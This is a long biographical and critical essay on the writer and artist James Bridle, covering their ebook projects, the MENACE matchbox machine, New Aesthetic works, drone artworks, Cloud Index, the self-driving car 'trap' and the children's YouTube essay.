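# James Bridle: from computer science to art and writing on technology

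## Studies, publishing and digital books, 2004 to 2015

James Bridle (born 1980) is a British writer and artist who works on computing and its effects on politics, culture and the living world. They wrote *New Dark Age* (2018) and *Ways of Being* (2022), and they regularly criticise artificial intelligence (AI) as large companies build and sell it. Bridle published "The Stupidity of AI" in the Guardian in 2023 and was still writing on the subject in July 2026, for the Humanist Review of AI. In Vermeulen's *Interview with James Bridle*, for the Brussels arts centre Bozar, they say the threat comes from the way people implement AI, not from AI itself. Bridle studied the field at university and likes to build a version of a machine before judging it.

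Bridle took a master's in Computer Science and Cognitive Science at University College London (UCL) and wrote their dissertation, in 2004, on creative applications of AI. Cognitive science is the study of how minds work, using methods from psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and computing. In an older biography, Bridle adds that they specialised in linguistics and AI. Bridle's personal pages are the main source for these details, and some other sites contain errors. The Berlin theatre Hebbel am Ufer, on its page *James Bridle*, credits them with a PhD in AI, which Bridle does not claim. Some art sites give their birth year as 1987, which would make them about seventeen when they wrote the dissertation. Bridle and their gallery, NOME, both give 1980.

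### Into publishing, and back to computers

By graduation Bridle had come to "hate computers", according to Prospect's *James Bridle* (2022), and looked for a career in traditional books. They worked in editorial, production, marketing and publicity, but don't say when. One employer was the independent publisher Snowbooks, where the blog post *Glimpsed through a veil of fusty empiricism* (Rob, 2011) calls Bridle an "ex-Snowbooker". By March 2009, according to The Blog Herald's interview *Behind The Tweetbook*, they were a consultant on web projects to HarperCollins, Random House, Hachette and Granta.

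Bridle was drawn back to computers by the ebook and the publishing industry's refusal to think about it. They founded the blog booktwo.org in September 2006 out of frustration with trade publishers (those who sell to the general public) for ignoring new technology. Most of the projects that followed began with a similar impatience and were quick and cheap. In June 2007, a Sunday evening conversation about gatecrashing the official London Literature Festival led to *London Lit Plus*, a rival festival in which anyone could hold an event by submitting it to a website. Bridle built the site in twelve hours. The festival opened at the end of that month with almost 30 events, according to *LonLitPlus Update* (M@, 2007).

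In 2008 Bridle designed and programmed an online edition of Doris Lessing's novel *The Golden Notebook* for the Institute for the Future of the Book, where readers talked to each other through annotations. The same year they started bkkeepr, which let people track and share their reading through Twitter, and Bookkake, a small print-on-demand publisher of erotic literature. Bridle said in HuffPost's *Publishing Interview* in 2010 that Bookkake had absolutely succeeded, proving that one person with a laptop could run a real publishing house and also that there was very little money in it.

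The most polished product came from Apt, a studio where Bridle worked on a line of iPhone books called Enhanced Editions. The first title, Nick Cave's novel *The Death of Bunny Munro*, went on sale in September 2009 after just over a year of work. A reader could search the text, change the type, set bookmarks and scroll by tilting the phone. In *Enhanced Editions* (2009), Bridle singled out the synchronisation between the text and the audiobook, which let someone stop reading, listen for a while, and return to the page without losing their place. Cave read the audiobook. The app also had eleven videos and a soundtrack by Cave and Warren Ellis, and Apple picked it as one of its best apps of 2009, according to The Literary Platform's *The Death of Bunny Munro* (2010). Bridle was less sure about the extras, and told HuffPost a few months later that publishers were realising they could add things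 to ebooks, but that whether they should was "an entirely different question".

Artists' eBooks, which Bridle was running by early 2010, gave experimental writers the plain epub format, the standard for ebooks outside Amazon, to see what they would do with it. Tony White's cut-ups (texts assembled from pieces of other texts) regained links to their sources, and a book by Niven Govinden got a soundtrack. In Rhizome's *Artists' eBooks Unbound*, an interview from June 2011, Bridle called the project a failure. It had started from a file format instead of an idea, and the format was the problem because an epub can link to the internet but can't hold anything live from it. Bridle now thought the interesting literary experiments were happening inside blogs, wikis and Twitter.

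### The whole life of a book

These products reflected Bridle's view of what a book is, set out in an April 2010 essay on Allen Lane, the founder of Penguin. Agate Publishing's *Doing it the Penguin way* (2010) quotes the essay with approval. Bridle argued that any long piece of writing is a book, on paper or on a screen, and that a book is defined by time rather than physical form. That time includes the hours someone spends reading it and what comes before and after. Bridle therefore wanted publishers to make the whole process visible, from the months of writing and editing to the conversations that follow. Big Think's *Publishing Fearlessly* highlights Bridle's phrase for this, "the full life of the book".

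The fullest version is *Walter Benjamin's Aura* (2010), a talk Bridle gave in Frankfurt that October. They drew a book's life as a timeline. It starts as an advertisement for itself, then someone reads it, and afterwards it sits on a shelf as a souvenir of the reading. An ebook serves only the reading stage, and does so poorly. You can't write your name in it or find your old pencil marks twenty years later. On this view, the familiar complaints that ebooks smell wrong or can't go in the bath miss what people lose.

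In March 2010 Bridle told HuffPost that the essence of a book was that you can hold it in your hand, and that phones had made ebooks popular for this reason. The following year they told Rhizome that physicality was a red herring. The interviewer, Sarah Hromack, disagreed and pointed to magazines, which people credited the new tablets with reviving. Bridle called that a temporary blip and said they were prepared to be proved totally wrong. The earlier position seems better. How an object sits in the hand has a lot to do with how long people spend with it, and the argument about time is compatible with that.

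In the Frankfurt talk, Bridle proposed Open Bookmarks, a common format for saving and sharing the notes and highlights people make in ebooks. Apple's reading app made bookmarks hard to copy, and Amazon's Kindle put them on the web but kept them inside Amazon's system. To explain why this mattered, Bridle drew on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who had argued in the 1930s that mechanical copying strips a work of art of its "aura", its unique presence and the history of its ownership. Bridle reasoned that digital copies of a text are worth almost nothing, but one reader's marks in it are an original, so the aura could return in the form of annotations. In a comment the next day, Bridle acknowledged that Benjamin thought the loss of aura was partly a good thing, because it made art more democratic, and wrote that this required more thought.

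Some people had a more practical objection: they didn't want strangers reading their notes, or feared that shared margins would fill with spam. Bridle answered in *Selfish vs Social* (2010) that the project was mainly about letting people store and export their own bookmarks. In 2011, *Open Bookmarks 2* scaled the project back, replacing the planned technical standard with a checklist of good practice that readers could use to judge devices. Unlike a standard, the checklist didn't need Amazon and Apple to cooperate, only customers who cared. But Bridle became firmer about the underlying principle, writing, "The reading experience belongs to the reader." They also warned against "another 1984", a reference to Amazon's remote deletion in 2009 of copies of Orwell's novel that customers had bought.

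### A learning machine made of matchboxes

While working on ebooks, Bridle also returned to the subject of their degree. For a lecture at the Playful conference in London in October 2009, they built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, a machine of 304 matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The British AI pioneer Donald Michie had designed the machine and built one in 1961. Bridle (2009), in *MENACE*, describes Michie's version as a thought experiment, and Hackaday's *Computer learns from tic tac toe* (2009) reported that Bridle had found no evidence of an earlier build. Hackaday's readers soon pointed out that Michie had built one, and one reader remembered helping to make such a machine at a Wiltshire school in the early 1970s.

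Each box stands for one layout of the board that the machine might face. Chalkdust's *Menace* explains that only 304 boxes are needed because the machine always moves first, finished games need no box, and layouts that are rotations or reflections of each other share one. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. A human operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, and sees which bead has fallen into a small partition. The operator makes the move matching that bead's colour, the opponent replies, and the operator goes to the next box.

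The learning happens after the game. If the machine has won, the operator adds a bead of the colour it played to every box it used. If it has lost, the operator removes one from each. Suppose, to take simple numbers, that a box offers three moves and holds two beads for each:

| Beads for the chosen move | Beads in the box | Chance of that move next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (before the game) | 6 | 33% |
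| 3 (after a win) | 7 | 43% |
| 1 (after a loss) | 5 | 20% |

A second loss with the same move would take its last bead, and the machine would never play it there again. (Hackaday's claim that the machine can't make exactly the same mistake twice holds only where the lost bead was the last of its colour.)

This procedure doesn't identify which move lost the game. A blunder at the end also removes a bead for the opening move, even if the opening was fine. Over many games this mostly evens out, since good openings appear in more wins than bad ones. Builders also tend to put more beads in the boxes for early moves, so that a single result barely changes the odds. In Chalkdust's account, draws also earn a reward, which matters because two careful players will always draw. After enough games the machine is close to perfect, and an opponent can only draw or lose.

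This is machine learning in a form that anyone can examine. Machine learning makes a program improve at a task from examples or feedback instead of rules written by hand, so nobody tells MENACE to take the centre square or block a row. Learning by reward and punishment is called reinforcement learning. The field started with games, as the roboticist Brooks has written, and a small game suits the method because using one box per position is practical. This quickly becomes impractical for larger games. According to a Hackaday reader, Bridle's website also had a matchbox design for the board game go that would be slightly bigger than the Crab Nebula.

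Larger problems can't have a box for every case, so they are usually handled with a neural network, a system of many adjustable numerical connections. Edmonds, in *Chapter on Machine Learning*, calls these numbers weights. They determine what the network computes, and a small change in them makes a small change in the result. Training adjusts them to give better answers, much as the operator adjusts the beads. The beads in a matchbox show how likely each move is, but a weight in a large network means very little by itself because it contributes to many different answers, so even the network's makers find its workings hard to understand. Bridle later emphasised this problem. They told Madsen (2017), in *James Bridle*, that machine learning now helps decide who gets a mortgage, and that the specific reasons for its decisions "are almost impossible to know". In the same interview they said they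 were never really satisfied with a project unless they understood how it worked, which plausibly explains why they filled 304 matchboxes for a single lecture.

### The Iraq War in twelve volumes

Bridle made another prop for a talk the following year, and this one got much more attention. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, and Bridle printed every change made to the article on the Iraq War between December 2004 and November 2009. The 12,000 changes, between six and seven a day, filled almost 7,000 pages of small type in three columns, bound as twelve hardback volumes.

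The talk, at the dConstruct conference in Brighton in September 2010, was about how easily digital culture disappears. Its main example was GeoCities, where millions of people had made their first web pages before Yahoo deleted it. In *On Wikipedia, Cultural Patrimony, and Historiography* (2010), Bridle argues that people obsessed with facts need a better sense of historiography, the way history gets written, and that Wikipedia happens to record this process in full. "Everything should have a history button," they wrote. On American radio, in WNYC Studios' *Hitting Print on the Iraq War*, they described what the volumes contain. In some edits, vandals erase the whole article to write an insult, and someone restores it within seconds. In others, editors fight over whether to give prominence to the estimate of the dead from the organisation Iraq Body Count or the one from a study in the medical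 journal *The Lancet*. Someone who read only the finished article would see a figure but not the dispute over it.

*Should everything have a history button?*, from the American National Council on Public History, called Bridle's twelve-volume set a fantastic visualisation of how Wikipedia handles a contentious subject. The Institute for the Future of the Book had held since 2006 that the truth of a Wikipedia article lies in its edits, and *the truth is in the back and forth* (2010), on its blog if:book, expressed hope that Bridle's experiment would lead to better tools for reading them. Some of the blog's readers were unimpressed. One thought the set's bulk showed how ludicrous it would be to study every change, and added that the truth is not halfway between two sides when one of them is lying. Another said that a simple chart of Wikipedia's silliest edit wars was more useful than all twelve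 volumes.

This criticism is right if the books are judged as a reference work, and Bridle more or less agreed. They told WNYC Studios that they liked to think of the set as "a bad visualization", one that doesn't make it obvious how you should use it. The set does show how much argument went into a medium-sized web page.

The Iraq War volumes also mark Bridle's move from publishing to art, because they made their point as objects displayed on a table and nobody needed to read them. Enhanced Editions and bkkeepr were for readers to use. Bridle told The Blog Herald that even the book of their own tweets they had printed in 2009, also not for sale, was partly a test of layout software. Bridle records in *Iraq War Wikihistoriography* (2010) that galleries in the US and Europe exhibited the volumes. NOME's list of Bridle's group exhibitions starts in the same year, with a show in Oslo about the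 social web in the physical world. In a biography for the website HiLobrow, Bridle listed "artist" after editor, publisher and writer.

Bridle left books gradually. They wrote a regular column on electronic reading for the Observer newspaper from March 2012 until August 2015, according to their own list of writings. The older biography puts its start in 2011, but the list is probably more reliable because it gives months. By the time the column ended, Bridle was much better known for the New Aesthetic, the name they gave in 2011 to signs of digital technology and machine vision in the physical world.

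## The New Aesthetic, drones and machine vision, 2011 to 2017

On 6 May 2011 Bridle wrote a short blog post, mostly links to pictures, for the Really Interesting Group, a London design partnership. Bridle was tired of waiting for jetpacks and wanted people to look with new wonder at the technology they already had. Bridle (2011) called the collection a "mood-board for unknown products" in *The New Aesthetic (+10)*. The collection continued on Tumblr, a blogging site suited to pictures, where readers could send in their own finds.

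The first post linked to Telehouse West, a data centre in East London with a facade patterned like enlarged pixels, and to CV Dazzle, make-up and hairstyles that the artist Adam Harvey designed to confuse face-detection software. According to Domus' *Stories from the New Aesthetic* (2012), Bridle later became fond of a satellite photograph of the border between Namibia and South Africa. It shows fields in two blocks of shimmering green squares beside the Orange River, in the middle of a desert. Bridle held that people today can hardly see the squares as anything but pixels.

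The fields differ from the other two examples. Telehouse's architects borrowed the look of a screen and Harvey designed for a camera, but the farmers did neither, so any change is in the person looking at the photograph. Bridle wanted the name "New Aesthetic" to cover both such design choices and this change in the viewer.

The idea reached a much larger audience on 12 March 2012, when Bridle ran a panel at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. The four speakers were Joanne McNeil, the editor of Rhizome; the designer Ben Terrett; the artist and developer Aaron Straup Cope; and the writer Russell Davies. Bridle opened by complaining about the retro tweed, leather and blackboards then filling London's shops, and about the belief behind this fashion that only the past is authentic. They described glitches and pixels as a visual shorthand for the way people now collaborate with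 machines, knowingly or not.

The American science fiction writer Bruce Sterling discussed the New Aesthetic in his closing speech at the festival and then in an essay for Wired that April. The 5,000-word essay drew a great many responses, according to The New Inquiry's *Desiring Machines*, which compares Sterling's mixture of praise and caution to the way one talks to a younger sibling. Sterling treated the Tumblr as the start of an art movement and wanted the movement to develop more ideas quickly.

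### The argument over the New Aesthetic

Many of the people who responded to the New Aesthetic thought it had little substance. In *The Banality of The New Aesthetic*, Jackson (2012) granted that Bridle had found interesting things, but complained that Bridle hurried from one to the next on the Tumblr without engaging with any of them. Jackson called the project a meme and wrote, "Memes require instant satisfaction. Art requires depth." Jackson added that people who had studied glitches, hacking and remixing for years would find nothing new in it. He also reported an objection from the philosopher Ian Bogost, who liked the project but wanted it to consider the hidden lives of all sorts of objects, not just computers.

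The New Inquiry's objection was more political. The Tumblr was full of surveillance cameras, drones and tracking, but almost everyone discussing it was a man, and they mostly treated being watched as a new experience. The essay quotes the writer Madeline Ashby, who pointed out that women had lived with being watched long before closed-circuit television.

Bridle closed the Tumblr in May 2012, which started another argument. The digital humanities scholar David Berry called the closure high-handed in *Taking Care of the New Aesthetic* (2012), a post on the blog Stunlaw, because readers had supplied much of the material and Bridle had not explained the decision or discussed it with them. The closure didn't last, and when Bridle reposted the original essay in 2021, they described the Tumblr as ongoing.

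Bridle (2013) gave their full answer in *The New Aesthetic and its Politics*, published on their blog in June 2013 and in the book *You Are Here* the following year. By "aesthetic" they had meant only "what it looks like", and they had not realised how much the word meant to art critics. Bridle saw the images as a starting point for investigating the systems that had produced them. For example, a photograph of Google's Eric Schmidt in a flak jacket came from a 2009 visit to Iraq, when Google promised to digitise the National Museum's collection. Anyone who looked into it would come to ask who owns a country's digitised heritage and what Google was doing in diplomacy. Bridle argued that critics had missed this because people in the arts knew too little about technology. Bridle refused to write a manifesto because it would fix the subject too early and because they thought readers should explore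 it themselves.

This is more convincing about Bridle's interests than about the Tumblr. The Tumblr's pictures came with almost no commentary, and seeing only a man in a flak jacket didn't show that a reader lacked technical literacy. Bridle had also told Design Observer, in an interview that Jackson quotes, that the New Aesthetic was "not criticism, but an exploration; not a plea for change". A year later, Bridle described it as "a form of critique" that was deeply engaged with politics. It seems more likely that the politics grew as Bridle worked, and the works they were making at the time are better evidence of those politics than the Tumblr is.

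### Drone Shadow

A Drone Shadow is the outline of a military drone, drawn on the ground at full size. Bridle made the first two in London and Istanbul in 2012. A third was on the Brighton seafront in May 2013, and MoMA's *Drone Shadow* credits it jointly to Bridle and the Norwegian designer Einar Sneve Martinussen. Making one requires the aircraft's measurements and some paint or tape, but no software. Bridle later published a free handbook with plans for the four most common types of drone. *Drone Shadow Handbook* (Bridle, 2013) records that people have since drawn many shadows without the artist's involvement.

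Drones were hard to see because they flew high over distant countries and rarely appeared in newspapers or films. Bridle gave a further reason to Bucher (2013) in *Machine visions*, saying that people will criticise a policy or a politician but back away from a technology because they assume they can't understand it. A government that carries out its policy with drones therefore attracts less argument. Anyone can look at a drawing of a drone on a pavement and see how big it is, without any technical understanding.

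Commentary from the Museum of Modern Art in New York compares the Drone Shadow to the chalk outline at a crime scene and calls it a memorial to the nameless victims. Bridle (2013) goes further in *Australia*, calling it "a diagram of a political system". The outline can't be such a diagram by itself, because it doesn't show who ordered the aircraft, who flies it or under what law. Bridle's essays add those details, and a government agency helped to do so in Brisbane.

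The Brisbane Writers Festival asked Bridle for a fifth drone shadow in September 2013, to stay for a week in front of the Queensland State Library. Bridle chose the Global Hawk, the largest military drone then flying, with a wingspan of more than 35 metres. The United States had flown secret Global Hawk missions from Australian bases between 2001 and 2006, and a group of amateur aviation historians eventually exposed them. Australia was also negotiating to buy the aircraft to watch for migrants at sea.

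The state agency in charge of the site, Arts Queensland, refused permission on 19 August "after stakeholder consultation". Bridle thought the location was the problem, flew out anyway and proposed an outside wall of the library instead. Arts Queensland rejected that too, saying there was not enough time, and an official said on the phone that there had never been a full consultation. On 4 September the festival learned of another reason. The Queensland Museum next door was about to open an exhibition of ancient treasures from Afghanistan and had invited members of the local Afghan community, whom the drone might upset, though nobody had asked them. A producer at the museum later told Bridle that the museum had no objection.

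The next day Arts Queensland relented, on condition that the drone was gone by Saturday morning, when the museum's event began. In *Statement on the Brisbane Drone Shadow*, Bridle recounts offering instead to remove the drone after only 24 hours and replace it with a sign explaining that Arts Queensland had requested the removal and that the artist disagreed. Arts Queensland refused the sign, and Bridle withdrew the work and called the affair censorship.

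This is Bridle's version, and Bridle says neither the festival nor the authorities ever published another. If it's accurate, "censorship" is a fair word for the agency's conduct, since the agency wanted to keep particular visitors from seeing the picture because of its content. But Bridle could have displayed the drone for about a day and a half and chose not to.

### Dronestagram

Dronestagram, which Bridle ran for four years from autumn 2012, showed the places that drones attacked. After a reported strike in Pakistan, Yemen or Somalia, Bridle looked up the details in the records of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that compiles them from local papers and news agencies. Bridle then searched for the location using press reports, Wikipedia and local government sites, often in machine translation from Arabic. They took a satellite image of the place from Google Maps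 and posted it to Instagram, Tumblr and Twitter with a short summary. People scrolling through friends' holiday photographs would see a few roofs and a dirt road from above and read that people had died there.

In the New Statesman (2012), Bridle said the aim was to make these locations a little more visible and "a little more real." The pictures are limited because they are ordinary map images, not photographs of the attack, and the people who live there are too small to see. In *Dronestagram*, Bridle conceded that they were still just foreign landscapes, but hoped that people who had become good at intimacy online might also become better at empathy.

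Dronestagram's use of Instagram mattered more than its images, because it showed the strikes to people on an app they already used. The geographer Derek Gregory compares the project with a phone app by the American artist Josh Begley that would have alerted users to every reported US strike. Unlike Dronestagram, Begley's app needed approval, and Apple rejected it because many people would find it "objectionable", as Gregory recounts in *Drone geographies*.

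The drone works brought Bridle their first significant honours. Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, gave Dronestagram an honorary mention for interactive art in 2013, according to ZKM's *Dronestagram*. By 2014 Bridle had also won an Excellence Award from the Japan Media Arts Festival and the Graphics Award in the Design Museum's Designs of the Year, according to a biography by the PinchukArtCentre in Kyiv.

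In June 2013 the Corcoran gallery in Washington gave Bridle a solo exhibition of *A Quiet Disposition*. The work is a database modelled on the Disposition Matrix, the US government's system for keeping track of terrorism suspects and ways to capture or kill them. Bridle also drew a Reaper drone next to the White House.

### Deportation and citizenship

Bridle told Bucher that after their work on drones they wanted to move on to the legal and political systems around the aircraft, and not only talk about "weird sexy planes". Two works from 2015 did this, both about who belongs to a country.

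*Seamless Transitions*, at the Photographers' Gallery in London from February to April, showed digital reconstructions of places through which the UK deports people. Bridle had reported on the subject, which the headline of their Guardian article that January described as a hidden world. The technique came from architecture. Bridle had long been interested in the computer-generated pictures that developers use to sell unbuilt towers, and in the "render ghosts", the cut-out people in them. At SXSW they had quoted a maker of such pictures, who said that whatever he put in, even as a placeholder, got built. *Seamless Transitions* used the same kind of image to show existing places that the public didn't see. People made the reconstructions without machine learning.

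*Citizen Ex* was a browser extension that counted each site a user visited as evidence of a tie to some country and displayed the running total as the user's "algorithmic citizenship". Someone in Manchester who had never left England might be classed as mostly American. The calculation didn't require machine learning either. Introducing Bridle's lecture in Minneapolis, Walker Art Center's *Superscript 2015 Keynote James Bridle* (2015) explained that this matters because users' data passes, without their knowledge, through countries whose laws may apply to it. Algorithmic citizenship can change with every click, unlike an ordinary passport, which rarely changes and whose holder knows what it says.

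By this point Bridle had begun to doubt the method behind all these works, which was to make the invisible visible. In *A Quick Chat with Superscript Keynote Speaker James Bridle*, they told Wisneski that this had been a defining principle of their work, but also the part of it they had "the biggest problem with".

From April to July 2015, the Victoria and Albert Museum in London showed Bridle's *Five Eyes* in an exhibition that also displayed the smashed remains of a hard drive that had held documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Bridle's first solo exhibition at NOME, *The Glomar Response*, took place that summer.

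### Cloud Index

Bridle had already used weather data for *A Ship Adrift* in 2012. Wind readings from a weather station on a London rooftop steered an imaginary ship, so a five-mile-an-hour wind from the west moved it five miles east in an hour. As the ship drifted, the software gathered texts that people had tagged with nearby locations and scrambled them into messages, using the kind of simple program used to write spam. Bridle told Bucher that it was "not intelligent in any meaningful way".

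*Cloud Index* used a working neural network. The Serpentine Galleries in London commissioned it and put it online on 29 September 2016, three months after the UK voted to leave the European Union. Visitors saw satellite-style pictures of clouds, each paired with a possible referendum result. One showed the sky that would supposedly accompany a 100% vote to remain.

In *Technology*, Bridle explains that the system was a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The first generates fake images, and the second classifies images as real or fake. The first adjusts its connections to make fakes that the second misclassifies, while the second adjusts its own to detect them. Eventually the first can produce convincing images of things that don't exist. Bridle compares this process to an ideal democracy or a neoliberal market, in which competition brings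 the best to the top.

The real images were more than 15,000 satellite pictures of the UK. Bridle combined them with six years of opinion polls on the referendum, compiled by the Financial Times, so that the network would associate cloud patterns with levels of support. Training took about fourteen hours on a server rented from Amazon, and would have taken a couple of weeks on a laptop. Given a voting result, the network could then generate an image of a corresponding sky.

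Bridle introduces *Cloud Index* as a system for predicting votes from the weather, but the user supplies the vote and the network draws the clouds. It will draw clouds for any number, whether or not votes and weather are related. Bridle reports that the images for Remain were cloudier and those for Leave clearer. This is weak evidence of a link, because polls and seasons both change over months, and a few sunny months in which Leave happened to do well could produce the same pattern. The training data also included no polls near 100%. Bridle calls the two most striking images "artistic renderings" and says that they are highly speculative.

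*Cloud Index* makes most sense as a parody. It proposes, deadpan, that governments should seed or disperse clouds to get the election results they want. In an accompanying essay, Bridle (2016) attacks the idea that with enough data people can model the world, predict it and so control it. Bridle calls this computational thinking, the belief that computation and more data can solve any problem. They trace it to the first digital computers, which simulated atomic explosions and forecast the weather. In its place they propose "cloud knowledge", which accepts that the world is too complex to master.

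*Cloud Index* demonstrates the problem well, since it used real satellites, real polls and a respectable neural network to produce a forecast nobody should believe. But the parody is easy to miss. Morris (2016) wrote in *Will sunshine mean Hillary, and rain bring on Trump?*, an article for The Art Newspaper, that the work produced "surprising correlations".

### A circle of salt

For *Autonomous Trap 001*, Bridle parked a car near Mount Parnassus in Greece on 14 March 2017 and poured two rings of salt around it, a solid one inside a broken one. On a road, drivers may cross such a pair of lines from the broken side but not from the solid side, so a car that obeyed the markings could enter the circle but not leave. Exhibitions of the work show a large photograph of the result, and there is also a video.

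The car in the photograph wasn't self-driving, although the texts beside it describe a self-driving car in a trap. ZKM's *Autonomous Trap 001*, from the art and media centre in Karlsruhe, says that the car can't leave "without breaking its own programming". Bridle told Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* that they didn't have a self-driving car, partly because of the cost, and that the car in the picture was a research vehicle for building their own. The photograph therefore illustrates an idea that Bridle hadn't tested. They said the principles were sound, which is plausible for a car that steers only by painted lines. A car that also relied on a stored map, or that could cross a line to get around an obstacle, might drive out.

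Bridle used machine learning in the research behind the photograph. They fitted the car with cameras, wrote software, built neural networks, and trained them by driving the roads around Parnassus. A common way to do this is to record the camera's images and the driver's steering, then adjust the network until it can predict the steering from the images alone. As with the matchboxes in 2009, Bridle wanted to understand the machine by building one. They had relied on help for *Cloud Index*, particularly from the artist Gene Kogan, but this time they worked alone to show that anyone could do it, given a lot of privilege and luck. They released the code, but said they wouldn't entirely trust what they had built.

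The same drives led to *Gradient Ascent* (2017), a twelve-minute film of a journey up the mountain. The title is a pun on a method for training neural networks. The method changes the network's connections in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the score, like a walker who always takes the steepest way up. The caption in Bridle (2019), in *Failing to Distinguish between a Tractor Trailer and the Bright White Sky*, describes a drive by a self-driving car, which seems to conflict with what Bridle told Vice.

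That essay shares its title with the exhibition at NOME, from April to July 2017, where Bridle presented the results of the research. The title refers to a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white lorry trailer that neither the system nor the driver had distinguished from the bright sky. Bridle was less worried about such failures than about who would own the cars. Bridle told Vice that they didn't see why the cab drivers of the future shouldn't chalk lines on side streets to stop the self-driving Ubers that were putting them out of work. Asked what came next, Bridle said they were mostly writing, about "the new dark age".

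## Two books on technology and intelligence, 2017 to 2022

Before finishing the book they had mentioned to Vice, Bridle had an unexpected success with "Something is wrong on the internet", an essay about YouTube videos watched by very small children. They published it on 6 November 2017 on the blogging site Medium because they didn't want the material "anywhere near" their own website, according to The White Review's *James Bridle's 'New Dark Age'*. In some of the videos, the heads of Disney characters floated about to nursery rhymes until they met the right bodies. In another, the cartoon pig Peppa had a bloody trip to the dentist.

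In a TED talk the following April, transcribed in Amara's *The nightmare videos of childrens' YouTube*, Bridle explained how such videos come about. Video makers earn advertising money from views, and views depend heavily on YouTube's software, which recommends videos that resemble popular ones. Makers therefore fill their titles with popular terms such as "surprise eggs" and "Paw Patrol", then film or animate something to match. Many viewers are too young to use a website, so autoplay picks the next video for them. A successful video makes its search terms more valuable, and more makers copy it. Bridle (2021), in *The Great Distractor*, compares the software to a traffic system that detects drivers slowing down to look at a crash, infers that they like crashes, and causes more.

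This loop can frighten children without anyone intending it. Trolls and parodists use the same characters and keywords as the nursery rhyme videos, so their videos end up in the same queue. Bridle also thought that software was assembling some of the videos automatically, but said it was impossible to tell which. The claim about automation is the weakest part of the account, though the loop would work just as well with low-paid human animators.

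Bridle said that a child could get from a cartoon counting train to a masturbating Mickey Mouse within a dozen steps. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, measured how often something like this happens. They simulated a toddler who starts from a search such as "Peppa Pig" and clicks on recommendations at random. The simulated toddler had a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks. The abstract calls such an encounter "likely", which is wrong for a single session. But if a child did this once a day, and each day's chance were independent, the chance of at least one encounter in thirty days would be about 66%. These figures are rough because they depend on a program that classified 84.3% of videos correctly, and they cover the main site, not the separate YouTube Kids app.

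### What YouTube changed

The essay went viral within days. That same week, YouTube announced that it would age-restrict such videos when users flagged them, which would also keep them out of YouTube Kids. It told reporters that it had been working on the policy for a while and was not responding to the coverage, according to *YouTube Is Finally Doing Something About These Highly Disturbing Videos* (2017). On 22 November, Wright wrote in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had closed more than 50 channels in a week, removed thousands of videos, and taken advertising off another 500,000.

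Bridle probably deserves some credit for the speed and scale of YouTube's November removals, but none for its rule against advertising on these videos. The New York Times had published its own report on 4 November, and SiliconANGLE's *Google takes steps to crack down on vulgar YouTube videos* (2017) credits Bridle and the Times together. The Sun had covered the problem in July 2016. YouTube had an obvious reason to deny that it was giving in to pressure, but the advertising rule does date from June 2017, and YouTube had already applied it to three million of the videos.

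When Papadamou and colleagues checked the videos their reviewers had labelled disturbing, YouTube had removed only 20.5% of them.

The media scholar Buckingham (2018), in *The trouble with Peppa Pig*, agreed that Bridle's essay seemed to have pushed YouTube to act, but saw it as part of a long history of adults worrying about what small children watch. He thought most of the gory Peppa videos were parodies, perhaps by people who had watched too much of the original. Other readers replied that parents shouldn't leave toddlers alone with YouTube, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's Algorithm Recommends Disturbing Videos To Kids*. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't change the video makers' incentives. Bridle admitted in the essay to having no idea how YouTube could fix the problem without shutting down.

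The TED talk, which had 7.8 million views by 2024, extended the argument to credit reports, insurance and policing, where companies and governments also automate decisions using data that nobody has properly examined. Bridle opposed leaving moderation to machine learning, which they defined as "software that we don't really understand how it works". (The matchboxes of 2009 are a counterexample, since anyone can count the beads.) Bridle didn't much like the alternative either, in which badly paid contractors see the worst videos first. They asked for systems that their users could understand.

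### The Distractor

Bridle returned to children's attention in *The Great Distractor*, which traces the YouTube problem back to *Sesame Street*. In the late 1960s the programme's makers hired the Harvard psychologist Edward Palmer to find out what small children would watch. He put a slide projector next to a television showing an episode. The projector showed a new image, such as a rainbow or an Escher drawing, every seven and a half seconds. Observers noted every six and a half seconds whether the children were looking at the programme, and the producers fixed or dropped the parts during which children watched the slides instead. Finished episodes held attention about 85 to 90% of the time.

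Bridle sees YouTube as Palmer's device on a global scale, without the curriculum. Both select material by measuring attention, but Palmer's team first decided what children ought to learn, then measured whether they were watching.

Bridle rebuilt the device as an installation, *The Distractor*, which Kunsthaus Zurich showed from June 2023 to June 2024 and then kept for its collection. An old television plays the first episode of *Sesame Street*, from 1969, beside a carousel of about ninety second-hand slides. The researchers' attention charts, which Bridle found in an archive in Maryland and copied by hand, hang on the walls. An accompanying web page shows a random work from the museum each time someone opens a new browser tab. In the blog post *The Distractor* (2023), Bridle writes that the device mesmerises them because "I don't know how I feel about it". In Bridle's account, it helped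 millions of poor children but also marked a moment when society chose screens over kindergartens.

### New Dark Age

The book, *New Dark Age*, came out in the summer of 2018 and included an expanded version of the YouTube essay. It criticises computational thinking, which Bridle had already attacked in the essay for *Cloud Index*. The book adds the example of an early computer that IBM installed in a former shoe shop in Manhattan in the 1940s so that passers-by could watch it through the window. They couldn't see that it was simulating hydrogen bomb explosions. An everyday form of computational thinking is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement, as when drivers follow a satnav down the wrong road.

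More data does not always bring more understanding. Bridle's example, in New Humanist's *What's wrong with big data* and again in the book, is Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards), the observation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950, even as laboratories automated their searches. But Jack Scannell and colleagues, who named the law, blamed brute-force screening for only part of the decline. They also blamed stricter regulators, overspending, and the difficulty of improving on drugs that already work well.

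A second reason is that some people can see how the systems work more easily than others. Amazon's warehouses store goods in an order that only the software can follow, so workers can't find anything without a handheld device to direct them. On the roof of Hillingdon Hospital in west London, a trading firm's microwave dishes relay financial data while the hospital below is short of staff. In May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down 600 points in about five minutes, and some shares sold for a penny. The index had mostly recovered within half an hour.

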